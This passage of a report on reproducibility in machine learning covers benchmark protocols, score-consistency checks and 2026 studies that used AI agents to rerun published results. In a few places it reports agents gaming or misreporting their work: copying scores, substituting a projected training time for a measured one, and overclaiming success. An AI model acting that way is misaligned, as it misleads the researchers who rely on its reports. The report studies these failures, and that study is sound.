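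Leakage probably explains much of the fall on DEAP. Liu and colleagues say the original ACRNN study allowed pieces of the same recording into both training and testing. The shared protocol also trains on 60% of the DEAP data instead of 90%.

On SEED, both protocols train on 60% of each person's recordings, so the amount of training data can't explain the drop. Using the test data to choose the best training pass probably explains part of it, since none of the original set-ups had separate validation data.

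The shared protocol also changed the order of the methods. DGCNN, from 2018, ranked ninth among the ten methods with published accuracies for this task on SEED, but it came first under the shared protocol. A support vector machine, included as a simple baseline, reached 75.1% and beat half of the 16 neural networks tested on this task. Liu and colleagues suggest that EEG datasets are too small for the strengths of complicated networks to show.

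The rebuilt methods averaged only 3.85 points below their published accuracy, but this is weak evidence of how well a typical method in the field can be reproduced. The researchers chose most of the methods partly because the rebuilt results agreed with the published ones. They started with the 20 methods that recent papers most often used for comparison and kept only those they could reproduce to within 10%, which left 13 methods from twelve papers. They then added four others.

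### Choices inside the shared protocol

A mistake in a shared protocol affects every method tested under it, and agreement between studies may hide the mistake. For example, LibEER uses three sessions from each person in SEED-V, one of its datasets, and treats each session as a different person. In the test meant for new people, the same person could then appear in both training and testing.

An overall ranking also depends on how the tasks are counted. Liu and colleagues ranked the methods on ten tasks and added up points for each place. DGCNN came first among models made for one person, with 275 points against 259 for the runner-up. But six of the ten tasks come from two datasets, DEAP and MAHNOB-HCI, because the researchers counted pleasantness, excitement and the combination of both as separate tasks. Counting each dataset once would change the totals and might change the order.

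The researchers also tested their rule for choosing the final version of a network. On the four-emotion task in MAHNOB-HCI, CDCN reached 52.0% accuracy and ranked second of five networks when they used the validation data to choose which training pass to keep. When they instead added the validation data to the training data and kept the last pass, CDCN reached 40.4% and ranked last. On another dataset, its accuracy hardly changed.

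Chance could account for some of this. When Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with five different seeds, which changed both the random parts of training and the data split, CDCN's accuracy varied by up to about 20 points. They recommend using the same seed for all methods because the methods' scores often rose and fell together. That removes some of the noise from a comparison, but the result still depends on one arbitrary seed, so averaging over several would be safer.

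### When researchers swap study designs

Researchers who invent a method usually also choose how to test it. They may pick data that suit the method, or keep adjusting the method until it does well on the data they picked. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for such effects by pairing methods made for the same job and testing each on the other's study design (the datasets, rival methods and measures of success).

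The team reran four methods using working code published by their developers, instead of reimplementing them. All four did well when the team repeated the original tests, but three did worse on the other design.

PINSPlus and NEMO both use molecular data to sort cancer patients into groups that are meant to differ in survival time. On its developers' 34 datasets, PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in 25, more than any rival. On NEMO's ten datasets, with NEMO's rivals and measures, PINSPlus ranked sixth of eight methods on average evidence for a difference in survival. NEMO stayed ahead of its rivals in both evaluations, although it found significant differences in only 16 of the 34 datasets.

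Both designs used data from the same public archive, and all ten of NEMO's cancer types were among PINSPlus's 34. In its original tests, PINSPlus had found significant differences for nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues attributed the change mainly to how the two teams prepared the data. For one type of lung cancer, PINSPlus's developers had 110 patients left after preparation, while NEMO's had 341. NEMO's developers also kept only the 5,000 most variable measurements of one kind of chemical mark on DNA, while PINSPlus's kept up to about 375,000. Two papers can therefore cite the same archive and disease but test on very different data.

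The other pair of methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, look for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Their developers had tested them mainly on simulated data. SFMEB ranked first in 13 of its own 15 simulations but below every rival in 17 of MBCdeg's 24. MBCdeg ranked below every rival in 10 of SFMEB's 15. The rankings depended heavily on the simulated data and only slightly on the choice of rivals.

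Nießl and colleagues see no sign in these four papers that developers rigged their tests, and they offer other explanations. SFMEB's developers say that it works without first rescaling the data, and they had tested it on data where rescaling easily goes wrong. SFMEB could not benefit from this in the simulations used for MBCdeg. The researchers also point out that four methods are far too few to estimate how often new methods disappoint.

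NEMO's success suggests one safeguard, reusing the design of an earlier comparison. Its developers took theirs from a comparison they had published before NEMO existed, so they couldn't easily have shaped it to suit NEMO.

### Who tunes the rivals

A method may also do worse in a shared test because the people running the test don't know the method well. When Nießl and colleagues moved a method to new data, they kept the settings from its original paper, and they decided on these settings before seeing any results. This avoided favouring one method, but they admit that the method's developers might have chosen better settings. PINSPlus's developers, for example, might have rescaled NEMO's data first.

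The two cancer papers both used an older method called SNF for comparison, but one limited it to at most five groups of patients and the other to at most 15, among other differences. The choice of settings changed SNF's results considerably, though neither version was consistently better.

Uneven effort can also bias comparisons of re-implemented methods. Liu and colleagues used tuning and experience to fill in details missing from the original papers. They found that small adjustments improved DGCNN, which then won their comparison. They don't say how much the adjustments helped or whether they looked equally hard for improvements to the other methods, so some of DGCNN's lead may come from the extra work spent on it.

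A team can give each method "the same tuning effort" in several ways. It can use every method's default settings, which favours methods with good defaults. It can try the same number of settings for each method, which favours methods with few settings. Or it can ask each method's developers to tune their own, as Nießl and colleagues suggest. That comes closer to showing what each method can do at its best, but most users will not have the developers' help. For them, a test by competent outsiders is more informative, provided they report what they tried.

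### Freezing the protocol

Two sensible protocols can rank different models first. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, measured how often this happens in air pollution forecasting. They used daily readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 425 European stations away from traffic and industry and from 365 monitors in the United States.

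Three forecasting models were compared at every station in two common ways. A *static split* trains each model once on the earlier part of the record and tests it on the later part. A *rolling-origin* evaluation moves forward through the record, refitting the models at intervals and forecasting the days that follow. The two methods picked different best models at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones.

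That figure means little unless we know how often the winner changes even when the protocol stays the same. Monahan and da Silva therefore kept each protocol and changed only a minor convention within it. They moved the date on which training ended for the static split, and the refitting dates for the rolling evaluation. Each time, they retrained all the models and scored them on the same days. In Europe, the winner changed at only 0.8% of stations in one check and 4.9% in the other. Most of the disagreement between the two protocols must therefore come from something larger than these conventions.

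With nine models instead of three, the two protocols produced different winners at 60.2% of the European stations. A larger set of models is likely to contain more that are almost tied, and it matters little which of two nearly equal models wins. This percentage therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy someone would lose by picking the wrong model.

Researchers who choose a protocol after seeing the results can pick the one in which their own model wins. At about a third of these stations, switching between these two protocols would have changed the winner. Researchers can prevent this by *freezing* the protocol, which means writing down every choice before they look at the data that will determine the winner.

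Monahan and da Silva tested their own claim by fixing their procedure after the main analysis and running it once on 791 European stations they had set aside. Of these, 271 were background stations like those in the main analysis, and 520 were near traffic or industry. The two evaluation protocols again disagreed in much the same way. The paper is unclear about how the 271 background stations were set aside, because it also describes the 425 stations in the main analysis as all the eligible background stations.

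They also hoped to use a station's record to predict where the choice of protocol would matter most. They decided beforehand that the prediction would be worth using only if it explained at least 15% of the variation between stations. It explained 10.5%, and they reported that it had failed. Without a threshold fixed in advance, they might have called 10.5% a modest success.

A team that freezes its protocol can still choose a design that it expects to favour its own method, as Nießl and colleagues warn. Adopting a design that other researchers have published makes this harder, although that design may not test what is new about the method. Monahan and da Silva recommend also reporting how much the ranking changes under a few reasonable variations of the protocol. If a method wins with one set of refitting dates and loses when those dates move by two weeks, readers should know that before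 they choose it.

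## How to check a reported result and explain a gap

When a re-implemented method does worse than the published one, the quickest way to explain the gap is to work backwards from the published number, starting with the checks that need the least new work.

### An order for the checks

A second team should start by checking the original researchers' last step, which was to turn scores into a single figure. If the researchers published the score of every test sample, the team can recalculate the error rate without training anything. If the recalculated rate differs from the published one, the cause is almost certainly the threshold, the averaging or a misprint.

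Most researchers don't publish these scores. The team can still summarise its own scores with per-user and shared thresholds, and with the mean and the median, to see whether any summary comes close to the published figure. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that didn't explain how it combined several distances between formulas into one number. An AI agent that reran the code added up four distances and reported 60 instead of their mean, 15.

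Next, the team should run the authors' trained model in its own evaluation code, as Singh did with LeWorldModel. If the authors released their evaluation code too, the team can also test its own model with that. Suppose a paper reports an error rate of 6.0% and the rebuilt method gets 9.0%. The four combinations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Authors' evaluation code | Team's evaluation code |
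|---|---|---|
| Authors' trained model | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Rebuilt model | 6.2% | 9.0% |

Changing the evaluation code moves the result by 2.8 points and changing the model moves it by 0.2, so the team has rebuilt the method well and should look for the cause of the gap in the evaluation. The team needs the authors' list of test samples for this comparison, because a new test set drawn from the same data may include samples that the authors' model was trained on, which would inflate that model's score.

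The team then copies the paper's exclusions, split and summary method as closely as it can. If the gap closes, the team can switch back to its own choices one at a time and record how much each change affects the result. It should also test all the changes together, because their effects can overlap.

A bug in the data can look like a difference in protocol, so the team should also check the data that the evaluation code loads. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the released code gave all 10,000 test images the same label. An AI agent that ran this code got a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 8.898. Another run, with the correct labels, got 2.288; the paper had reported 2.303.

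If a team tries enough settings, some wrong combination will probably produce the published number, so it is risky to keep trying until that number appears and then stop. The people who reproduced results for Wang and colleagues had to fix every unspecified choice before they saw a score, and they could not discard a valid run just because it disagreed with the paper. Freezing a protocol is the same precaution. A gap that remains after these checks is still a useful finding if the team lists what it tried.

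### Whether a gap is larger than chance

Some gaps need no explanation, because two studies that recruit different people will differ by chance. With the spread between users that Georgiev and colleagues found, a standard deviation of 5.57 points, and 40 users in each study, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

√2 × 5.57 / √40 = 1.25 points

About 95% of such pairs will differ by less than 1.96 times this, or 2.4 points. With 400 users in each study, the limit falls to about 0.8 points. Georgiev and colleagues produced a gap far larger than either limit, between 4.9% and 13.8%, by changing the protocol.

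This calculation is wrong for a team that reuses the original recordings. Both results come from the same people, so the differences between people largely cancel out. The team should subtract one EER from the other for each user and check how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is 2 points, a mean difference of more than about 0.6 points across 40 users is unlikely to be due to chance. The team can only do this if the original authors publish their per-user EERs.

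Training adds another kind of chance, which a team can measure by repeating its own runs. Wang and colleagues write the result of one attempt as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the result to expect on average from doing exactly what the paper specifies, D is the shift caused by doing something different, and ε is chance. Averaging many runs makes ε matter less but leaves D unchanged, so a team that has misread the paper can get the same wrong answer very precisely.

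To decide whether a published figure fits n repeated runs with mean m and standard deviation s, they use a *prediction interval*, the range in which one more run would probably fall:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For a 95% prediction interval from five runs, t is about 2.78. Suppose the runs give EERs of 8.1, 8.4, 8.6, 8.9 and 9.0%. The mean is 8.6% and the standard deviation is 0.37 points, so the interval runs from about 7.5% to 9.7%. A published EER of 7.9% falls inside it, but one of 6.4% does not. A 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend only about 0.5 points either side of 8.6% and would wrongly rule out 7.9%, because it leaves out random variation in the published figure. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the published figure is the best of many runs.

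A second team often has to judge by eye whether its results match the published ones. Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth (2022), in *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks*, reran two methods that help medical reviewers skip irrelevant papers. Both original teams had released their code but not their datasets or software versions, and the main software library they used had 27 releases in 2020 alone. The scores, which measured roughly the share of reading saved, differed from the published ones by an average of 3.59 points for the first method and 17.63 for the second.

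Kusa and colleagues say they replicated the first method but could not replicate the second. Their judgment seems reasonable, but they could not test either gap for significance because both papers gave only mean scores. The second method did 42 points worse than published on one dataset and 17 points better on another, so selective reporting alone would not explain its gaps.

### Scores that no experiment could produce

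A reader can find some errors without the data or code. Suppose a test set has 40 positive cases, such as patients with a disease, and a paper reports a *sensitivity* (the share of positive cases the model finds) of 0.91. Finding 36 cases gives 0.900 and finding 37 gives 0.925, so no whole number of cases gives 0.91.

Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, a free program that applies this reasoning to 20 common classification scores. It also applies a related test to three scores for numerical predictions. The user enters the numbers of positive and negative cases, the reported scores and how the paper calculated those scores. For a single test set, the program searches for a combination of correct positives and correct negatives that would give all the reported scores.

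To be cautious about rounding, the check allows an error of one unit in the last reported decimal place. For a reported sensitivity of 0.91, it would accept any value from 0.90 to 0.92, which just includes 36 out of 40 (0.90). It would reject a reported 0.910, because the accepted range would then be only 0.909 to 0.911, and no fraction out of 40 falls within it.

In Kovács and Fazekas's example, a model finds 81 of 100 positive cases and correctly rejects 850 of 1,000 negative ones. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity 0.81 and its F1 score 0.4894, and the program reports no inconsistency. If the user enters 110 positive cases instead of 100, the program reports one. To four decimal places, 89 out of 110 is 0.8091 and 90 out of 110 is 0.8182, so a sensitivity of 0.81 is impossible. The test can therefore reveal that a team left out cases without saying so.

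Averaging over folds makes more scores possible. If every fold has the same number of positive cases, the average sensitivity is the same as the overall sensitivity, and 0.91 is still impossible with 40 cases. But suppose there are two folds, one with 15 positive cases and one with 25. A model that misses two in the first and one in the second has an average sensitivity of

(13/15 + 24/25) / 2 = 0.913

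which rounds to 0.91. Anyone using the test has to know, or assume, how the authors averaged and how many cases each fold contained.

Dividing the 1,100 cases in the example into ten equal folds also raises the number of possible combinations of correct positives and negatives from about 100,000 to about 3 × 10³⁰. Kovács and Fazekas therefore use *integer linear programming*, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of equations and limits, or proving that none exist.

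In an earlier study, Kovács and Fazekas applied the same kind of test to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Such a photograph shows a bright disc on a black background. A program that marks no vessels in the background gets all of it right, so its accuracy depends on whether the evaluation includes the background. If the program is right about 94% of the disc and the background fills 30% of the picture, including the background raises its accuracy from 94% to 95.8%. Kovács and Fazekas say that a flaw connected with this disc biased the ranking of methods in almost all the papers.

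In research on predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the womb, few of the recorded pregnancies ended early, so researchers created artificial examples by blending real ones. Doing this before splitting the data puts blends of test samples into the training set, which is leakage. Vandewiele and colleagues found overoptimistic results in 11 papers by re-implementing the methods. Kovács and Fazekas say the scores alone are enough to detect the mistake. This is plausible because the artificial examples also enter the test set, so the scores no longer fit the real numbers of positive and negative cases.

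An inconsistency found by a consistency test proves only that the reported scores could not have come from the assumed experiment. The cause may be a misprint, an unreported exclusion or a wrong assumption by the person running the test. Passing the test means little when there are many cases, because almost any score is then possible. With 40,000 positive cases, for example, sensitivity can be any multiple of 0.000025 from 0 to 1.

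### Five people and 1,463 results

In 2026 several groups checked hundreds of published results, using AI agents for much of the work. Wang and colleagues had the strictest procedure. They started with 742 papers that ICML, one of the field's main conferences, had named "spotlights" that year. Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. Wang's group drew 50 of the 241 at random and dropped 14 that lacked necessary files, needed too much computing power or relied on closed models. The main tables of the remaining 36 contained 1,463 results for the papers' own methods.

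Five people tried to reproduce these results on separate servers, starting from the same version of the authors' code. They could use AI agents but had to inspect the scripts themselves, and they could not reuse one another's work. Before combining their scores, they compared their set-ups with the paper and with each other. Where the paper and the code conflicted, they followed the paper. A result passed if the published figure fell inside the 95% prediction interval from the five scores. This interval had to extend at least 1% either side of the mean score.

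| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced, with a range of at most 10% among the five scores | 701 | 47.9% |
| Reproduced, with a wider range | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Would not run | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

In total, 1,029 results passed, or 70.3%. Among those that ran to the end, the share was 85%.

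The rule is lenient towards unstable results, because the interval widens as the five scores spread out. When the scores span 10% of the published figure, the interval typically extends about 13% either side of the mean. In nearly a third of the passes, the scores spanned more than 10%. The 70.3% also leaves out papers with no usable code, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't a rate for the whole conference.

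They then gave the 1,029 reproducible results to four AI models. Working from the authors' code, the models reproduced 68% to 89% of them. Each model reproduced more than 90% when given a package with repaired code, installation instructions, scripts to launch each experiment and a guide to the choices involved. Another AI agent had built these packages at an average cost of about $140 per paper. Much of the difficulty of a rerun therefore comes from missing knowledge that the first person to succeed could write down.

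Some results matched the published numbers but were not valid. In one round, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 869 results from the authors' code, but the automated auditor rejected 173 of them for faults such as copying a score or measuring something else. In another case, a model measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. The measured time would also have matched the published one, so comparing the numbers alone could not have revealed the substitution.

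### When agents have to rebuild the method

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues set a harder task because they didn't first check that people could reproduce the results. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, in three nearly equal groups according to what the authors had released. For each paper, they fixed in advance the experiment that needed the least computing to support its main claim, the result to match, how close the match had to be, and a limit on computing. One task was to use a paper's method to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

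A separate language model graded each attempt from 0 to 10 using its logs and files, and recalculated the metric from saved outputs when the records were unclear. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction and required a result within the tolerance, from the right experiment, with at most minor faults. Serious signs of cheating meant a score of 0. Three people also graded the attempts, one person per attempt, and the model's grades matched theirs fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82 for identifying successful attempts).

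| Agent | Code, data and trained model released | No trained model | No code | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 | 9 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 | 9 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 | 6 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 | 5 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 3.03 |

The agent succeeded in only 73 of the 400 attempts. The most common failure, in 76 attempts, was running the right experiment but missing the published number. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same computers, so some of these misses may be due to chance or to errors in the papers. In another 63 attempts, the agent implemented the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. It ran the wrong experiment in 46 attempts and measured the wrong released file, such as a different trained model, in 38.

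Lack of computing power was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. Agents that succeeded in rebuilding a method usually compared each new part with a figure in the paper before starting a long run, which is good practice for people too. Agents both overestimated and underestimated their own success. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the grader counted 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the grader counted 27.

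Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates understate what AI agents could do in 2026.

### Why the 2026 figures range from 8% to 70%

Other checks in the same year gave very different results. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for talks. According to a Chinese press account, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed full reproductions of 105 papers and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 cost more than $100,000.

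Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) was a public challenge held that summer. Anyone could choose a paper, have an AI agent test its claims and publish a log for an automated judge. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 266 of 2,226 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong. A single failed attempt by one agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

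These shares depend on how each study measured reproducibility. Wang and colleagues counted individual results and excluded papers without usable code, and 70% passed. SAI counted whole papers and required most of a paper's claims to hold up, and 8% passed. Two papers, each with seven reproducible results out of ten, would score 70% by the first rule and 0% by the second.

### What checklists and shared code can do

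Conferences have tried to prevent these problems with checklists on which authors state whether they have described their data, settings and code. The best-known programme began at NeurIPS in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues reported on it in 2021. According to Momeni and colleagues' summary of the results, more than 75% of submissions included material for reproduction when a checklist asked for it. Reviewers also rated papers with higher checklist scores as more reproducible, and these papers were more likely to be accepted.

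This is good evidence that checklists change what authors submit, but weak evidence that they make results more reproducible. Careful researchers probably both fill in checklists better and write better papers, and the reviewers may have given their opinions without running anything.

Authors can comply with a code-sharing rule and still leave out what a second team needs. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found code for 87 papers, but it found the code behind every traced result for only eight papers. It also listed 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between a paper's description and its code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% of them wrong. Iversen and colleagues point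 out that hardly anyone verifies authors' checklist answers.

Momeni and colleagues tested whether better documentation helps. In 47 sessions, people tried to run one of ten methods used in social science. They succeeded in 72% of sessions with the original public versions, 84% with improved documentation, and 90% when the software was also installed for them. With so few sessions, these differences could easily be chance. Errors fell more clearly, from 3.6 per session with the original versions to 2.9 with improved documentation and 0.8 when the software was also installed.

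In that study, people succeeded if they got the method to run, and their output was not checked against a published claim. Only 20% of those with preinstalled software said they could compare their output with a reference, so most could not tell whether a successful run had given the right answer.

Even perfect code sharing would leave a larger problem, because a rerun repeats any fault in the original protocol. If the code released with a swipe study contained the favourable choices that gave 4.9%, each successful rerun would make that figure look more trustworthy. Someone who rebuilt the method with realistic choices and got 13.8% would appear to have made a mistake.

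Shared code still makes such a fault much easier to find, because anyone can read how it splits the data and rerun the method with a different split. Georgiev and colleagues could not do this for the swipe studies with unclear splits, because the code for those studies had not been shared.

Reproducibility programmes give people a reason to check reported results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), held in various forms since 2018, became an official part of NeurIPS this year and accepted 16 papers. Its organisers ask for new insight into whether findings generalise as well as for reruns, and testing generalisation is more likely than a rerun alone to expose a faulty protocol. The challenge's effect on the thousands of papers that nobody re-examines is unknown.

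Authors could make their results easier to re-examine by releasing each test sample's score, labelled with the person and session it came from. Another team could then change the threshold, the exclusions or the summary in minutes, and would have to retrain a model only if it changed the split or the impostors.
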